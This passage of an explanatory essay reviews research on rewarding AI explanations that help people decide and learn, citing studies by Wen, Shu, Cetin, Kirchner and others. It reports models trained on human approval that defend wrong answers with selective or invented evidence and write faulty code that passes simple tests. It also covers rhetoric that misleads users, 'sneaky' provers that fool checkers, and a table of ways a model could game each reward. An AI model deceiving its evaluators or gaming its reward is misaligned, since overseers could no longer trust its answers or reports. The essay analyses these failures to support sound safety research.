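| Clarity rating (out of 5) | – | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Gap between the two (points) | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| Score on new questions a week later | 50% | 49% | 56% |

Students who saw the real explanations learned more, scoring 6 points higher on the later test than students who saw only answers. The placebic text had no such benefit, so the improvement came from the explanations' content.

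The results for checking are less impressive. The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was 13 points larger with real explanations than with placebic text. It was only 3 points larger than with answers alone, and students accepted slightly more wrong answers. The researchers needed both comparison groups to show that most of the 13-point difference came from the harm done by fluent but empty text.

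Researchers could use the same experiment to check text scores, ratings and model readers. They would give different groups of students explanations from several models, and see whether each measure ranks those explanations in the same order as the students' test scores and the number of errors they catch. In the invented results, the clarity ratings of the two texts differ by only 0.1 points, although one text taught the students something and the other did not.

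## Training models to write explanations that help

A developer can turn any measure of an explanation into a training target. The model writes explanations, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce text that scores well. Researchers call the score a reward, or a proxy reward if it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. A measure that works for comparing finished explanations can fail as a reward, because training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps readers.

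### Rewarding approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that tuning on preferences relies on two stand-ins for the real goal, a correct answer. Developers collect people's quick judgments, then train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those judgments, because asking people about every text would cost too much. The reward model inherits people's weaknesses, so if confident arguments sway people, they will also score well with the reward model, and tuning will produce more of them.

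Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories or write programs. Paid evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes, and their error rate on programs rose from 31 to 46 percent. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

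Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the story experiment. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but had almost no way to make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reran one version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human judgments or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

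The size of the original effect is therefore doubtful, but Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products tuned on users' feedback. Their correction also suggests that the danger is greatest when whoever judges an explanation can't check it. A reward model without access to the story can reward an argument only for how it sounds, and a person rating an explanation of an unfamiliar subject has much the same limitation.

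*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a shopping task. After preference tuning, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80 percent, but the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

### A reward based on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded explanations for leading people to the right decision. People had to decide whether a short online post came from a person or an AI. The project had six steps:

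1. **Collect posts.** The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarized each one and wrote a new post from the summary. This gave 4,520 posts, of which the researchers set aside 60 percent for collecting decisions, 25 percent for training and 15 percent for the final test.
2. **Write explanations.** GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 explained each post in the first group with a list of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict. The researchers kept two different lists for each post.
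3. **Collect decisions.** Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 decisions on a public website. Each list of hints received about four decisions.
4. **Fit a simulator.** The researchers trained a program to predict people's answers from the post and the hints.
5. **Train the writer.** They trained Qwen 3.6, an openly available model, to write hints that would lead to correct answers according to the simulator.
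6. **Test the hints.** New people judged new posts with the help of the trained model's hints.

The volunteers in step 3 were right 51.3 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. They correctly identified 61.2 percent of the human posts and 41.2 percent of the AI posts, so they judged about 60 percent of each kind to be human-written.

The simulator used Qwen 3.6 to convert a post and its hints into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks then estimated from these numbers how likely a person was to answer "AI", and the simulator averaged their estimates. On posts it had not seen, it correctly predicted 71.0 percent of people's decisions. A version that received only the post predicted 60.8 percent. Always predicting "human" would have scored about 60 percent, so nearly all of the simulator's improvement over that baseline came from the hints.

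One detail of these results is puzzling. Shu and colleagues compare the simulator's 71.0 percent with a maximum of 72.9 percent, which is how often a decision matched the majority answer for the same post and hints. But with only four decisions, many will match the majority by chance. If four people each flipped a coin, the average match would be:

(2/16) × 100 + (8/16) × 75 + (6/16) × 50 = 69 percent

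The true maximum should therefore be well below 72.9 percent, and it is hard to see how the simulator got so close to that figure on new posts, unless some lists received far more decisions than others. Someone should check the simulator's accuracy independently, but the final test's results don't depend on it because that test used real people.

### The reward and the training loop

In the reward formula, *q* is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person who sees the hints will answer correctly:

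reward = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

The logarithm is the natural one. Good hints and misleading hints might score as follows:

*q* = 0.8: 1 + log 0.8 = 1 − 0.22 = 0.78

*q* = 0.2: 1 + log 0.2 = 1 − 1.61 = −0.61

The lower limit of −5 applies only when *q* is below about 0.0025. The logarithm gives more weight to fixing bad hints than to improving good ones. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12. Shu and colleagues did not test whether using the logarithm works better than using *q* itself.

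During training, Qwen writes eight lists of hints for the same post, and the software calculates a reward for each. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four lists score 0.78 and four score −0.61, the first four get +1 and the others get −1. Training then makes Qwen more likely to write hints like the first four and less likely to write hints like the others. Small penalties discourage long lists and large departures from the original model's writing. The simulator stays the same throughout, and no people take part in this step.

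For the final test, Shu and colleagues recruited 693 people, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen, which differed in what their training had rewarded. The table shows estimated accuracy after adjusting for differences between posts and between people.

| Basis of the training | People | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
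| People's decisions | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Decisions by a language model playing a person | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Whether the model's own verdict was right | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A language model's preference between two lists of hints | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The version trained on people's decisions beat the next best by nearly 9 points (p = 0.001). With its hints, people recognized AI posts at a rate better than chance, which was not true of any other version.

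The second row suggests that a language model was a poor substitute for the volunteers. When Qwen played the role of a person, it identified 76.4 percent of the posts correctly, compared with 51.3 percent for real people. A simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions would have learned which hints suit a reader who can already spot AI writing.

The last row is weaker evidence against preference training than it appears, because a language model rather than people chose between the hints. For AI posts, the model chose hints about human-sounding features 84 percent of the time. People might have chosen better, but the experiment didn't test that.

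### Better decisions without better understanding

In the trial, one kind of training led to better decisions than three others. There was no group without hints, so the trial can't show whether or how much the hints helped. Ordinary hints may have done harm. The volunteers in step 3 did worse than guessing on AI posts, perhaps because the hints drew their attention to human-sounding features. Part of the improvement could come from removing this harm.

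The hints may also have given away the answer. One AI-written post was framed as coming from a student stuck on a project. For this post, the model trained on people's decisions generated a hint to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smooth sentences, while the model trained on preferences generated one about "emotional authenticity". A reader could guess the verdict from either phrase without knowing anything about AI writing.

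The decisions collected in step 3 suggest how large this effect could be. When the hints for an AI post described AI-like features, people were right 65.3 percent of the time. When the hints described human-like features, people were right only 37.3 percent of the time, so 62.7 percent went along with the misleading hints. In both cases, roughly 64 percent of answers followed the hints. Suppose the trained model's hints pointed the right way 85.7 percent of the time, which is how often the version trained on its own verdicts judged posts correctly. People who followed the hints at the same rate as before would then be right this often:

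0.857 × 64 + 0.143 × 36 = 60 percent

That is most of the way from guessing to 63.7 percent, and people could get there without becoming better at reading the posts. The calculation is rough because the researchers did not assign the direction of the hints at random. A better test would show people the hints without the posts. If they still identified the source 60 percent of the time, the wording of the hints would be revealing the answer.

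Shu and colleagues left out the verdict so that readers would return to the post and check the hints for themselves, which is a sensible precaution against overreliance. But if accuracy were the only goal, showing people a verdict that is right 85.7 percent of the time might work better. The case for hints depends on readers catching the model's mistakes. Most people who saw misleading hints about AI posts in step 3 did not catch the mistakes, and the published results of the final test do not show how people did with misleading hints.

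The uneven sizes of the four groups also need an explanation. If each of the 693 people had an equal chance of joining each group, the groups should have had about 173 people each, give or take 11. Groups of 119 and 230 are far outside that range. The researchers may have used unequal chances, or more people may have dropped out of some groups before making a decision. Uneven dropout would make the groups harder to compare.

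The trial did not test how well people judged posts later without hints. Accuracy rose by about 2 points for every ten posts a person judged, but people had hints the whole time, and the analysis did not check whether one group improved faster than another. A fairly inexpensive follow-up could test whether they had learned anything by inviting them back after a week to judge ten new posts without hints. If about 160 people in each of two groups returned, the test would have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

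### Rewards that don't need people

Collecting human decisions takes months, so other researchers have relied on models or software to score explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trained a model to explain maths and coding problems to another small model. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe its own behaviour, and judges scored whether the description matched that behaviour. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) rewarded explanations for the Italian medical-school entrance exam when they resembled those of human tutors. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) rewarded maths solutions that a much weaker model could check.

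| What earns the reward | Reader during training | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A student finds the correct solution more likely after reading the explanation | A small language model | State the solution and explain nothing |
| A rule the model gives for its own behaviour fits what it does | Language models acting as judges | Give a rule too vague to be wrong |
| The explanation is close in meaning to a tutor's | None; software compares the texts | Insert a false statement into otherwise similar text |
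| A solution is correct and convinces a checker | A much smaller language model | Learn the checker's blind spots |

Cetin and colleagues reward a teacher model for explanations that help a student succeed. The teacher receives both the problem and its solution and has to explain how to get from one to the other. To stop it from just stating the solution, the reward also penalizes steps that the student would not have expected from the problem and the explanation so far.

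The earlier problem about a driver's average speed shows how this works. Suppose an explanation begins "The answer is 40". The teacher knows the solution, so it gives "40" a probability of nearly 1 at that point, while the student might give it 0.05. The penalty at that word is about:

log(1 / 0.05) = 3.0

If the explanation first shows that the driver covers 120 miles in three hours, the student might give "40" a probability of 0.9, and the penalty falls to about 0.1. The full reward includes both the average penalty over the whole explanation and the penalty for the worst step, so that one step the student finds nearly impossible to predict still matters in a long explanation.

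Cetin and colleagues then trained new student models on the explanations and tested them on different problems without any explanations, a step that many studies of people leave out. The smaller students averaged 49.5 percent on three difficult tests, compared with 46.6 percent for students trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Explanations with higher rewards also tended to teach better. When the researchers sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a student on each, the correlation between reward and later performance was above 0.89.

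This is encouraging evidence that an immediate reward can predict later unaided performance, but the evidence covers only language models. A student model was trained on thousands of worked solutions, whereas a person might read one. People may also get stuck on steps that a model can follow easily.

**Predicting the model.** Pres and colleagues' method rewards explanations for a form of simulatability, which is how well they help a reader predict the AI system's own behavior. The researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.1, to state how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those involving discrimination. Judges then scored whether its actual responses fitted the stated rule. In one test, another model used the stated rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused only 36 percent of them before its explanations were trained, and 92 percent afterward.

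The first attempts often produced the rule "be safe", which fits almost any response and predicts very little. Pres and colleagues then asked for rules that specify what the model will refuse, what it will provide, and under what conditions. They also used judges with opposing ethical views, who were more likely to disagree about a vague rule. These measures depend on suitable examples, because a vague rule about refusals can score as well as a precise one if the model never refuses anything during training.

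A model can also make its explanations accurate by changing its behaviour to match them. If its explanation is that it refuses every request, and it does, the model is perfectly predictable but useless. So when Pres and colleagues trained behaviour as well as explanations, they penalized refusals that the stated rule did not call for.

**Similarity to a good explanation.** Pappone and colleagues measured how close in meaning each explanation was to a tutor's explanation of the same question. They gave separate rewards for a correct final answer and the right format. Three language models then compared the explanations and preferred those from the trained model. Its score implies it would win about 62 percent of comparisons with the original model.

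No students took part, so this shows only that the explanations scored well when other models evaluated them. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model might game the reward in unforeseen ways. One foreseeable risk is that an explanation could reach the right final answer and score well but still include a false statement, because scores of this kind can be high even when two sentences contradict each other.

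**Solutions that a weaker reader can check.** Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to get the right answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate. The researchers then tried a different method, which repeats two steps:

1. Train a small checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
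2. Train a larger model in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the checker. In the sneaky role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the checker.

In the next round, the checker trains on the sneaky solutions that fooled the previous checker, which makes it harder to fool. People also became better at judging the helpful solutions as training continued. In a pilot study with design flaws, they became worse at judging the sneaky ones.

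Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding only how convincing a solution was. In each round, they kept training until fewer than 20 percent of the solutions were correct. Checkers from later rounds took longer to fool, but people's judgments showed no clear improvement in the same flawed pilot.

With the main method, the model that learned to write checkable solutions reached about 60 percent accuracy, while the one trained only for correct answers reached about 80 percent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a checker can follow it. The pair got 56.9 percent of problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0 percent), while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 percent.

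Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Even if the solutions are easier to check, they might not describe how the solver reached its answer. That doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it does to one who wants to predict what the solver will do next.

### A reward for what people can do later

None of these methods rewards a model for what a person can later do without the explanation. The closest precedent is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained two versions of a chatbot that told shoppers about products. Language models playing shoppers rated one version right after the conversation and the other after seeing a simulated outcome, for example that the television they had bought lacked the resolution they needed.

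The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they found out what they had bought. For an explanation, the equivalent of finding out is a test some time later. A reward for learning could be:

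reward = average score of readers on new questions a week later − average score of people who read no explanation

Using this reward directly would be impractical. Shu and colleagues trained on 1,130 posts, with eight lists of hints per post and three passes through the posts, for a total of about 27,000 lists. Each list would need its own readers. If the model learned from 128 lists at a time and each set of test results took a week, training would take about four years.

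A more realistic plan would copy Shu and colleagues by fitting a simulator, but to later test scores instead of immediate decisions. Suppose researchers want four test results for each of 5,000 explanations, and a quarter of readers fail to return for the test. They would need about 26,700 readings to get 20,000 results. If reading and testing take five minutes each, the total is:

(26,700 × 5 + 20,000 × 5) / 60 = about 3,900 hours

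At $15 an hour, this would cost about $58,000, plus the work of writing and checking the questions. That is comparable to other research. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgment. At those rates, the 21,263 decisions that Shu and colleagues collected from volunteers would have cost $32,000 to $64,000.

The bigger difficulty is noise. With four readers, an explanation's average score would typically be off by half a standard deviation (SD), but the benefit of an explanation is often only 0.1 to 0.2 SD, so researchers could rarely tell which of two explanations was better. By pooling the results, they could still learn which features help in general. If half of the 20,000 results came from explanations with a worked example, for instance, they could detect a benefit as small as about 0.03 SD. The simulator would therefore learn what generally makes explanations good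 more easily than it would learn to judge a particular one.

Models could game this reward too. An explanation might contain the answers to the test, so researchers should write the questions separately and include cases that the explanation doesn't mention. They should also include false statements for readers to catch. A model might also find texts that the simulator overrates. To correct this, researchers could adapt Kirchner and colleagues' approach by testing the new explanations on new people after each round of training and refitting the simulator. Three rounds of data collection on this scale would cost about $175,000.

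A model that explains answers to overseers needs a different reward. The goal is a good decision now, so the reward can be measured immediately instead of after a week. But if the AI is usually right, rewarding correct decisions could favour explanations that persuade people to accept every answer. The researchers could prevent this by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, much as Shu and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI posts, and by scoring people's decisions on the wrong answers separately.
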